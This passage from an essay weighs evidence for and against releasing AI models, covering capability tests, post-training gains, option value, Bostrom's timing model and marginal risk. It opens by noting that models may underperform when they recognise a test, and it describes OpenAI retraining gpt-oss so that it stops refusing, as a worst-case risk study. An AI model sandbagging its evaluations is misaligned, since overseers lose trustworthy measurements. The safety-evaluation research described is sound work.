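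Models may also underperform when they recognize a test.

### How much a failed test should reassure people

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. If the model tests negative, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 7%.

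Imagine 1,000 models like this one. The ability is present in 200 of them, and the test misses 60 of those. It is absent in the other 800, of which 760 correctly test negative. The chance that a model with a negative result has the ability is therefore:

60 ÷ (60 + 760) ≈ 7%

Better elicitation might raise the detection rate to 95%. The test would then miss 10 of the 200 models that have the ability, and the chance that a model has it despite a negative result would be 10 ÷ (10 + 760), or about 1%. Whether either figure is low enough depends on the ability. A 7% chance that a model can help a novice start an epidemic is a great worry, unlike the same chance that it can write convincing spam.

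Repeating a poor test may not help. If the test misses some models by chance, a second negative result would reduce the 7% to about 2%. But if it misses them because the testers forgot to provide a web browser, it will miss the same models again.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the 70% test, someone who begins at 50% ends at about 24%, while someone who begins at 2% ends below 1%. Unlike the chance of rolling a six, these starting estimates are not based on measured frequencies. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, and one has a star. Based on those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that the chance is at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all three unseen sides have stars.

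Two people can disagree about whether a model "could" be dangerous, given the same test results, because they are answering different questions. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that the best methods for handling it are not always probabilistic. A developer should at least repeat the calculation with several starting estimates and see whether its decision changes.

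### Rule-out tests

Testers can get more reassurance from a model's failure by making the test easier. If someone can't boil an egg, you don't need to watch them cook dinner for 80 people to conclude that they can't run a restaurant kitchen. But you would learn very little about whether they could run one from seeing them boil an egg successfully.

A rule-out test applies the same logic to a model. It is easy enough that failing it is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Suppose that 99% of models with the capability would pass, but so would 40% of models without it. With the same starting estimate of 20%, a model that fails has about a 0.4% chance of having the capability, and a model that passes has about a 38% chance. Passing is therefore some evidence of the capability, but the model is still more likely than not to lack it.

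When a developer says that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the model has often passed tests like this. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, assessed 18 models and could not rule out that most of them had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks. The lab added that it would need more detailed study to claim anything further. This is a stronger claim than that the danger is conceivable, but a much weaker one than that testers have seen it.

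Rule-out tests have two weaknesses. First, a task that looks easy to people may be hard for a model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while it easily completes others that people find hard. A model might therefore fail a simple test and still have the harder capability that the test was meant to rule out. Second, strong models can pass every test. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in one set of hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. Testers then can't rule out much until they have harder tests, which take longer and cost more to build.

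### What people can add to a model later

Even a perfect test of today's model would not show what users could do with it next year. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much a model can improve after its main training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked at techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine or having it write out its reasoning, and estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement.

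A technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if a model without it needs five times the training compute to match a model with it. For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

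Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures are rough because they come from other researchers' published results, and people who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. Many of the gains were also limited to certain tasks. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, tried to predict later improvements and concluded that there was too little data to do so well.

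More recent experiments suggest that later models can also improve an earlier model's performance. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that when stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, its score improved in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study also found that scaffolds help less when the model they support is stronger. A developer that tests a model thoroughly before publishing its weights therefore can't assume the result will hold, because better models may later build better tools for it.

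Developers also keep training their own models. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and then a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. It completed the harder attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers treat a measured score as the least a model can do and keep a "safety buffer" between the measured capability and the level regarded as dangerous. If solving 60% of a set of tasks would be dangerous, and better tools might add 20 percentage points, the developer should start taking precautions at 40%. In a 2023 policy that the paper cites, Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and the whole evaluation as passed if the model passed half of the tasks.

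The drawback of a margin is that some models will cross the lower line and never become dangerous. An unnecessarily wide margin is potentiality reasoning expressed as a number. The developer should be able to explain why it chose 20 points and not 5 or 50, and the measurements above give it some basis for doing so. It also needs a smaller margin if it can monitor how people use the model and intervene, which is possible with hosted access.

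### Building the dangerous version first

OpenAI took a more direct approach before it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to add the capabilities that attackers might add to the larger model, rather than only estimating them. They point out that developers who release open weights usually test the version they publish, which refuses many harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

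The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version to do biology research with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges, using 264 from public competitions.

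On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it always refused to answer. The version retrained on biology scored above the human expert baseline, but it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that people could already download.

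The hacking version barely improved, scored below o3, and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues reason that failing these exercises strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, although passing them would not prove that it was dangerous.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High," the capability threshold in its policy. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained models also fell short, and the company released the weights. Evidence about what a model could become can therefore support releasing it as well as restricting it.

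The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But they may have understated what gpt-oss could do, because their scaffolds were simple and many of its failures on hacking tasks had little to do with hacking skill. It misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Someone might later write software that corrects these errors. The researchers tried several other ways of improving the results, but none added more than four percentage points.

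METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined the study for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations, 9 of which OpenAI adopted. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the retrained model scored on each test, but not how close it came to a result that would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its text.

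The OpenAI researchers also acknowledge that small additions could accumulate over a series of open models, like the small risks in Vredenburgh's example, until everyone has access to a dangerous capability.

### Forecasting capabilities

Some evidence about a new model comes from earlier models. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well the best models would do on several tests a year later. They first fitted a straight line relating the leading models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to test scores.

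The method's forecast for January 2026 was a score of 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much effort people would put into drawing out the models' abilities. The researchers warned that both figures might be too low because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

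Trends can also change quickly. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. A safety margin based on the first estimate would have been too narrow.

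Predicting when a particular ability will appear is harder still. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, explains that developers can predict a model's average error before training it, but individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Researchers may be able to get earlier warning by looking for the internal mechanisms that an ability requires. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested warning signs of this kind in 466 small training runs, with some success. But settings that worked in one type of run did not carry over to others, and one set of methods that seemed to work extremely well at first failed when the researchers checked it against a plan they had registered in advance. These results are not enough to expect such forecasts to work on a large commercial model.

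Forecasting works better for rare behavior in a model that already exists. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a certain kind of dangerous request. If testers make 900 such requests, there is about a 91% chance that the model will answer none of them. If the public makes 90,000, the model will almost certainly answer at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to the riskiest requests in a much larger set. For each request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even when it was tiny, rather than only recording whether the model gave one. They then measured how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added requests, and extended the trend. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts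 for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but such a rough estimate is still far better than concluding from 900 refusals that the model is safe. The method relies on the public's requests resembling the testers', so it could not have predicted the trouble with Morse code unless the tests had included some.

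### Testers look harder for harms than for benefits

A defender of the symmetry objection could accept all of this and reply that the same methods would uncover hidden benefits if testers looked for them. Testers have concentrated on dangers. AISI organizes its elicitation research around risks such as hacking and criminal misuse. Shanghai AI Lab designed its study around seven areas of risk and ran its tests of general ability at default settings. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an attacker would spend millions of dollars to make gpt-oss more dangerous, but didn't investigate what a hospital could achieve with the same money.

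If people search only for dangerous capabilities in models, those are the only ones they will find. After a few years, the list of surprising capabilities will look alarming, even if there are just as many undiscovered benefits.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a hidden dangerous ability and a 20% chance of a hidden beneficial one. Testers check only for the dangerous ability, using the test with 95% detection and 5% false alarms. The chance of danger falls to about 1% after a negative result and rises to about 83% after a positive one, while the chance of the benefit stays at 20% either way. So unequal testing doesn't always count against release, since after a negative result the beneficial ability looks much more likely than the dangerous one. It would be a mistake to treat the chance of the benefit as zero because nobody has found it.

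Researchers regularly test models on mathematics, medicine and programming, so it is also too simple to contrast well-measured harms with unmeasured benefits. Companies that sell models have a strong reason to make them do well on such tests. Pimpale and colleagues found that better scaffolds improved scores much less on Cybench, a hacking test, than on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test. They suggested that people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench. If so, people had searched harder for the useful ability than for the dangerous one in this case.

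Because many abilities are dual-use, one test can measure both a benefit and a risk. For example, a high score for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures is evidence of a benefit even if the tester records it only as a risk.

Most tests of useful skills cover uses that people already have in mind, and they measure skill rather than benefit. HealthBench, for example, measures how well a model answers medical questions, not how many patients recover. Tests for dangerous skills have the same limitation. A more direct method is to give the model to some people and not to others, then compare how well they do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes doing this for harmful tasks with a few models, then using the relationship between those results and ordinary test scores to estimate how much each new model would help someone cause harm. Researchers could use the same approach to estimate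 how much a new model would help nurses diagnose patients correctly.

Someone who favors testing mainly for dangers can reply that people find a model's benefits by using it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. A doctor who finds a valuable use for a model has good reasons to keep using it and to tell colleagues, but a criminal would want to keep quiet. It therefore makes sense for a developer with limited time to look for dangers first.

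That is a reasonable way to divide the work before a release, but a poor argument for withholding a model. Users can't discover what a model is good for without access to it, and the developer may then take the lack of known benefits as a sign that it gave up very little by withholding the model. Giving the model to a few hospitals or laboratories would provide some of the missing evidence. Use also reveals dangers, as it did with the bomb instructions, but somebody may have followed the instructions before the developer finds out.

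## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can often learn more before it decides. It can keep the weights private for another six months and still publish them afterward, but once it publishes them it can't take them back, whatever it learns later. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests worked out how to value keeping such a choice open.

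### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should allow irreversible development of wilderness if it will learn more over time about the benefits of preservation. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a similar choice about a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

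Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a government could clear a forest for farming, and botanists will know next year whether a valuable medicinal plant grows there. If the government waits, it can still clear the forest next year, but if it clears the forest now, the botanists' findings will come too late to matter.

A plain expected-value calculation misses this gain. Analysts usually compare the forest's estimated average value with the value of the farmland. But that average includes the cases in which the forest turns out to hold nothing special, and in those cases the government could clear it a year later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that using the average may seem irrational, but says that generations of analysts, Fisher included, have done it.

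Henry proved that this shortcut leads people to make irreversible choices too often, even if they aren't risk-averse. Option value therefore gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on maximin or any other rule that puts extra weight on the worst case.

The value of waiting doesn't make every irreversible action wrong. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual.

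### A two-period example

Suppose a model's known uses are worth 10 in each of two periods. Releasing it also has a 10% chance of causing a hidden harm of 200, a 10% chance of bringing a hidden benefit of 200, and an 80% chance of doing neither. The harm and the benefit are equally large and equally likely, as in the symmetry objection.

The developer has three options. It can release the model irrevocably now. It can wait one period while testers run a decisive test, then release the model unless it is harmful. Or it can offer hosted access now, find out during the first period whether the model is harmful, and withdraw access if it is, which limits the harm to 50.

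| Policy | Neither (80%) | Hidden benefit (10%) | Hidden harm (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release irrevocably now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 + 200 = 220 | 20 − 200 = −180 | 16 + 22 − 18 = **20** |
| Wait, test, release unless harmful | 10 | 10 + 200 = 210 | 0 | 8 + 21 + 0 = **29** |
| Hosted release, recall if harmful | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 + 200 = 220 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 16 + 22 − 4 = **34** |

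If the developer releases the model irrevocably, the hidden harm and the hidden benefit cancel, leaving only the 20 from known uses. Never releasing the model is worth 0, so someone who compared these two options would release it.

Waiting is better than either. The developer loses 10 because nobody can use the model in the first period, and another 1 on average because it gives up the ordinary uses of a model that turns out to be harmful. But it also avoids an expected harm of 20, which leaves it 9 better off than if it had released immediately. Waiting can therefore be better even when the potential harm and benefit are exactly equal, because the developer can find out which one the model has before deciding whether to release it.

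The gain from waiting for the test can be measured against waiting without it or against releasing immediately. Without new information, a developer that waited would still release the model in the second period, for an expected value of 10. With the test, waiting is worth 29, so the information is worth 19 to a developer that waits. But waiting beats immediate release by only 9, because the developer loses the first period's benefits.

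*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the value of learning if you wait from the net value of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who they thought had confused the two. The value of learning is never negative, but the net value of waiting can be. A company that says more testing would be useful therefore hasn't shown that it should wait.

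### When waiting stops paying

Waiting does well in this example because the developer learns something, the hidden benefit is still available later, and nobody can undo an open release. If any of these conditions fails, waiting may no longer be the best choice.

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, then waiting is worth only 10, and the developer should release the model now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about cases where more time cannot resolve ignorance. The developer must also be willing to act on what it learns. If it has promised investors a launch date and will keep the promise whatever the testers find, the test adds nothing to the value of waiting.

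Most tests fall between useless and decisive. With the earlier test, which has 70% detection and 5% false alarms, the developer keeps 95% of the 29, or 27.55. But it also releases 30% of the harmful models, each at a net loss of 190, which lowers the expected value by 5.7. Waiting is then worth about 21.9, only slightly more than the 20 from immediate release. If better elicitation raises the detection rate to 95%, waiting is worth 26.6. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on test quality.

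Sometimes people can learn what they need only by going ahead with a project. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for building the whole oil field, because a few exploratory wells may be enough. They also think research can settle many environmental questions, such as whether a wild plant has medicinal uses, without any development.

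AI developers face both kinds of question. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a simulated network, but they probably can't learn there how nurses will use it on a busy night shift. For that they may need a small hospital trial, like an exploratory well.

The hidden benefit may also shrink during the wait. If delay destroys a fraction *f* of it, the expected value of waiting becomes:

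29 − (0.1 × 200 × *f*) = 29 − 20*f*

This equals 20 when *f* is 0.45, so waiting is worth less than irrevocable release if delay destroys more than 45% of the hidden benefit. Most of the benefit of a better way to design bridges will probably still be there next year, but a treatment for an epidemic that will soon be over may lose almost all of its benefit, in which case waiting is worth as little as 9.

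Irrevocable release would also be better than waiting if the known benefits were worth more than 19 in the first period, instead of 10.

The case for waiting is much weaker if the developer can undo a release. In the example, hosted access is worth 34 because people can use the model while the developer learns about it. Compared with waiting, it gains 10 from the first period's use and loses 5 from the 10% chance of a harm of 50. It is better than waiting as long as recall limits the harm to less than 100, half the total harm.

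That is plausible if the harm builds up slowly, as when a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly bad financial advice. It is much less plausible if one user can get the design of a weapon from the model in an afternoon. The example also assumes that a period of public use reveals the danger as reliably as a decisive test would, but criminals have reason to hide what they do.

Even where all three conditions hold, option value may not be the most important consideration. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica that found option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that, in theory, the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails when people are very reluctant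 to accept less now in return for more later.

### The cost of delay

In the sums above, a gain next year makes up for a loss this year. That is reasonable for a business that loses some sales, since it may recover the money. But if a patient dies in the first period, they lose the whole benefit to delay, and a release in the second period can't compensate them, however many other people it saves.

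A delay can therefore be as irreversible as a release. The OECD notes the same problem with postponing action on global warming. Waiting may keep governments from wasting money they could never recover, but the planet continues to warm while they wait, and some of the damage may be permanent. A calculation that includes only one of these losses will be biased against the choice that causes it.

Waiting also may not prevent the harm. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the developer may have given up the benefits of releasing earlier for nothing.

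These points make it much harder to defend delay as a safe default. A company that withholds a medical model for a year can't excuse the resulting deaths by saying the decision was temporary. But people who die because of a released model can't be compensated either.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues in detail against long delays in developing and launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is less concerned with whether to release a particular model. The argument starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if left untreated, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

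In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it provides medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching it immediately increases average life expectancy if:

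(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold is that high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Each year of safety research reduces the risk by some percentage, but people continue to die in the meantime. The best delay depends on how fast the risk falls and on whether people value a distant year of life as much as a near one. These are the results when the starting risk is 50%:

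| Reduction in risk per year | Best delay if all years count equally | Best delay if future years count 3% less per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 11.9 months |

If all years count equally, the best delay is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. The first case agrees with the two-period example, in which a developer that learns nothing should not wait.

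The first row shows how sensitive the model can be. With a 50% chance of killing everyone and no progress on safety, the advice changes from launching immediately to never launching if people care just slightly less about more distant years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends an immediate launch again. The answer in such cases depends mostly on how much people want to live for centuries, which they can't settle by calculation.

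Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligent system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best strategy in the model is therefore often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before launching it.

One version of the model also includes imperfect safety tests. The developer keeps working until the results are good enough to launch, rather than choosing a date in advance. Compared with having no tests, this shortened the average wait in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and lengthened it in the other four. In one scenario the average fell from 6.3 years to 4.2. Committing to act on test results can therefore lead to an earlier release as well as a later one.

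Some readers strongly object to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter complained that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a more complicated moral view and doesn't represent what Bostrom would endorse all things considered.

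Several of the calculation's omissions do favor an early launch. It counts only people alive now, so it gives no weight to future generations, and it leaves out many people's wish that humanity continue after they die. Bostrom also agrees that a breakthrough against aging could justify waiting much longer, even if it came from ordinary medicine, but doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

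The numbers can't be applied directly to the release of one model. Delaying a new chatbot by six months doesn't deprive everyone of a chance to live for 1,400 years, and few people think releasing one carries a 50% chance of human extinction. Part of the argument still applies, though. People are already dying of things that AI might help to prevent, so the developer can't assume that waiting is harmless.

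### Rules for waiting and monitoring

Regulators can use similar reasoning to decide when to wait. Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) tries to reconcile the demand for precaution with the demand that governments consider how regulation affects innovation. A regulator can mistakenly block a harmless product or allow a harmful one. Kaivanto multiplies the loss from the first mistake by the probability that the product is harmless, multiplies the loss from the second by the probability that it is harmful, and divides the first result by the second.

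If the ratio is very low, the regulator should block the product without waiting for more evidence. If it is very high, the regulator should allow the product. In between, Kaivanto recommends a "wait-and-monitor" policy, in which the regulator's decision depends on what the evidence shows. The loss from wrongly allowing a harmful product includes the lost option value.

In the two-period example, a developer deciding at the start of the second period faces an expected loss of 29 from wrongly blocking the model and 19 from wrongly allowing it, a ratio of about 1.5. Under Kaivanto's model, a developer whose tests are useless should allow any product with a ratio above 1 and block any with a ratio below 1, so it should release this one. If the tests can distinguish harmful models from harmless ones reasonably well, 1.5 falls in the wait-and-monitor range.

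This may help explain why arguments about AI become so polarized. For people who don't trust any of the tests, there is no middle range. Someone who puts the ratio at 0.9 will then want a ban, and someone who puts it at 1.1 will want no restrictions, even though their estimates barely differ.

Kaivanto's practical example of waiting and monitoring is the regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a company offers a new product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while a regulator watches. The limits on time and scale keep the harm from a mistake small enough for the regulator to learn from the trial. In May 2024, for example, Britain's medicines regulator launched AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices.

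However, Kaivanto thinks that this approach doesn't suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their possible uses and estimate how bad each mistake would be. A regulator could use it to decide whether a model should read chest X-rays in a few hospitals, but not whether anyone should be able to download the model. Even weak precaution and weak support for innovation are easier to reconcile for a particular use than for a whole model.

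A waiting period also needs an end. Bostrom warns that a pause for safety work could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because the people in charge might say "not today" whenever the pause was due to end. A developer can reduce this danger by announcing in advance what it is testing for, how long the tests will take and what it will do if the results are unclear. It might promise to publish a model's weights after six months unless outside testers get the model to complete a simulated attack, and to extend the wait at most once.

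Governments can keep their own options open without necessarily delaying any model. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. That means hiring experts, setting up secure ways to test models, and passing laws that give officials the information and flexible powers they would need. Winter and Bullock think these preparations will take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger will start too late. They would spend almost unlimited public money on the preparations, because they think the AI transition is so important that even a 5% chance of improving it would justify the cost.

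They also point out that strict laws can be hard to reverse. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. That is a good reason to treat a restrictive law as itself at least partly irreversible.

A government's options differ from a developer's. An agency can order a company to switch off a dangerous hosted model, but even an expert agency cannot recall weights that the company has already published.

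## Unequal stakes and who is delayed

In the two-period example, the hidden harm and the hidden benefit were the same size. In a real release, one may be far larger than the other, and they may fall on different people. A company's customers might get slightly better software while strangers bear a small risk of an epidemic.

### Rare disasters and rare triumphs

People who favor restriction often argue that the worst outcomes matter most, even when they are very unlikely. Suppose a model causes $10 million of petty fraud every year and also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million a year, ten times the cost of the fraud, but someone who watched the model for a decade would almost certainly see only the fraud. A few years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Statisticians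 call such harms heavy-tailed, because a few extreme events account for most of the total, as they do for deaths in pandemics.

Benefits can be heavy-tailed too. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, law professor Rowell (2020) calls extremely good outcomes, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne diseases, "wonders." Like catastrophes, wonders are enormous, uncertain and likely to affect people for a long time. Rowell argues that policymakers analyze worst cases with increasing care but have no similar habit for best cases, so they may prevent wonders without noticing.

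Rowell attributes part of this neglect to loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. Loss aversion doesn't justify the neglect, but there is sometimes a good reason to give losses extra weight. A family that loses its whole income may starve, so the loss would hurt it more than doubling its income would help. This reason doesn't apply when both sides of the comparison are lives. A million deaths prevented then offset a million deaths caused, unless causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, as many people believe.

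The distribution of harms and benefits doesn't consistently favor either side. Disasters often hit poor people hardest, though Rowell points out that a hurricane can also destroy expensive vacation homes. A wonder such as a more nutritious crop may help the poorest people most.

### A loss that ends all later gains

A cure can benefit only people who are alive to use it. Human extinction would therefore end the benefits of every past and future discovery, and no later discovery could make up for it. People would die while a cure was delayed, but the survivors could still benefit from other discoveries.

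*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this difference to answer people who think AI's benefits justify its risks. Some advocates of speed say that with each year of delay, humanity loses a galaxy it could otherwise have reached. The paper replies that humanity would lose all such galaxies if it went extinct, and suggests reducing the risk to a negligible level, such as below 0.001% per century.

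If humanity would otherwise have a million equally good years ahead, a one-year delay loses one of them, while an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction loses 1,000 on average. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it removes more than a thousandth of that extra risk.

This result depends on giving distant years and future people full weight. Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting only people alive now. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that discounting can also change the answer. If people care less about later years, the early gains from rapid economic growth may outweigh extinction, even when extinction is certain to follow eventually. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss a century from now counts about 5% as much as the same loss today.

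The argument also covers fewer cases than people sometimes think. A terrible epidemic would leave survivors who could still benefit from later discoveries, so its harms can still be weighed against benefits in the ordinary way. The argument supports restriction only if release would make extinction more likely. If the model could help stop a virus that would otherwise kill everyone, the same million years would count in favor of release.

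### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose estimating it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already face without open models.
3. Find out what defenses already exist.
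4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that six left steps incomplete. This helps explain why people who had read the same research disagreed so much about open models.

Kapoor and colleagues then tried the steps on two threats. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers already had tools for this, there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable because anyone could adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, people had already harmed victims this way,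 and good defenses were hard to imagine.

The judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024, and Astra has since found and exploited flaws that nobody knew about. The same caution applies to an experiment on planning biological attacks, which two of the researchers cited in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* People with access to language models did no better than people with only the internet, but those models were much weaker than current ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the additional risk of open weights over closed models as unclear.

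Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only threats that somebody has already identified. It therefore can't show that an undiscovered ability is harmless. A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users may later fine-tune a model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

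### Compared with what?

The size of a marginal risk depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the annual chance of a successful attack of a certain kind was 1% in 2023, and each of the next ten models raises it by half a percentage point. The tenth model adds half a point compared with the ninth, but the ten together add five points compared with 2023, raising the annual chance to 6%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it clearly. Neither baseline is ideal. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that a fixed historical standard is clear and consistent but could hold developers back.

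Several companies' policies let them consider competitors' models when deciding what safeguards they need. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain why matching a careless competitor may still add to the danger. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, criminals would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Accidental harm can also increase, since more people will receive dangerous medical advice if two companies' chatbots give it than if only one does.

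There is also a moral objection. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the risk acceptable. A commenter replied with an example in which each of several developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

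The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the third developer adds so little risk only because disaster was already likely. In the laboratory example, the second laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, almost doubling it. A low marginal risk can therefore mean either that the model is fairly safe or that the world is already very dangerous.

### Harm on a small scale and on a large one

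People sometimes defend an open release by pointing out that teachers and textbooks already provide the same knowledge. This defense assumes that harms and benefits grow at the same rate as more people learn it.

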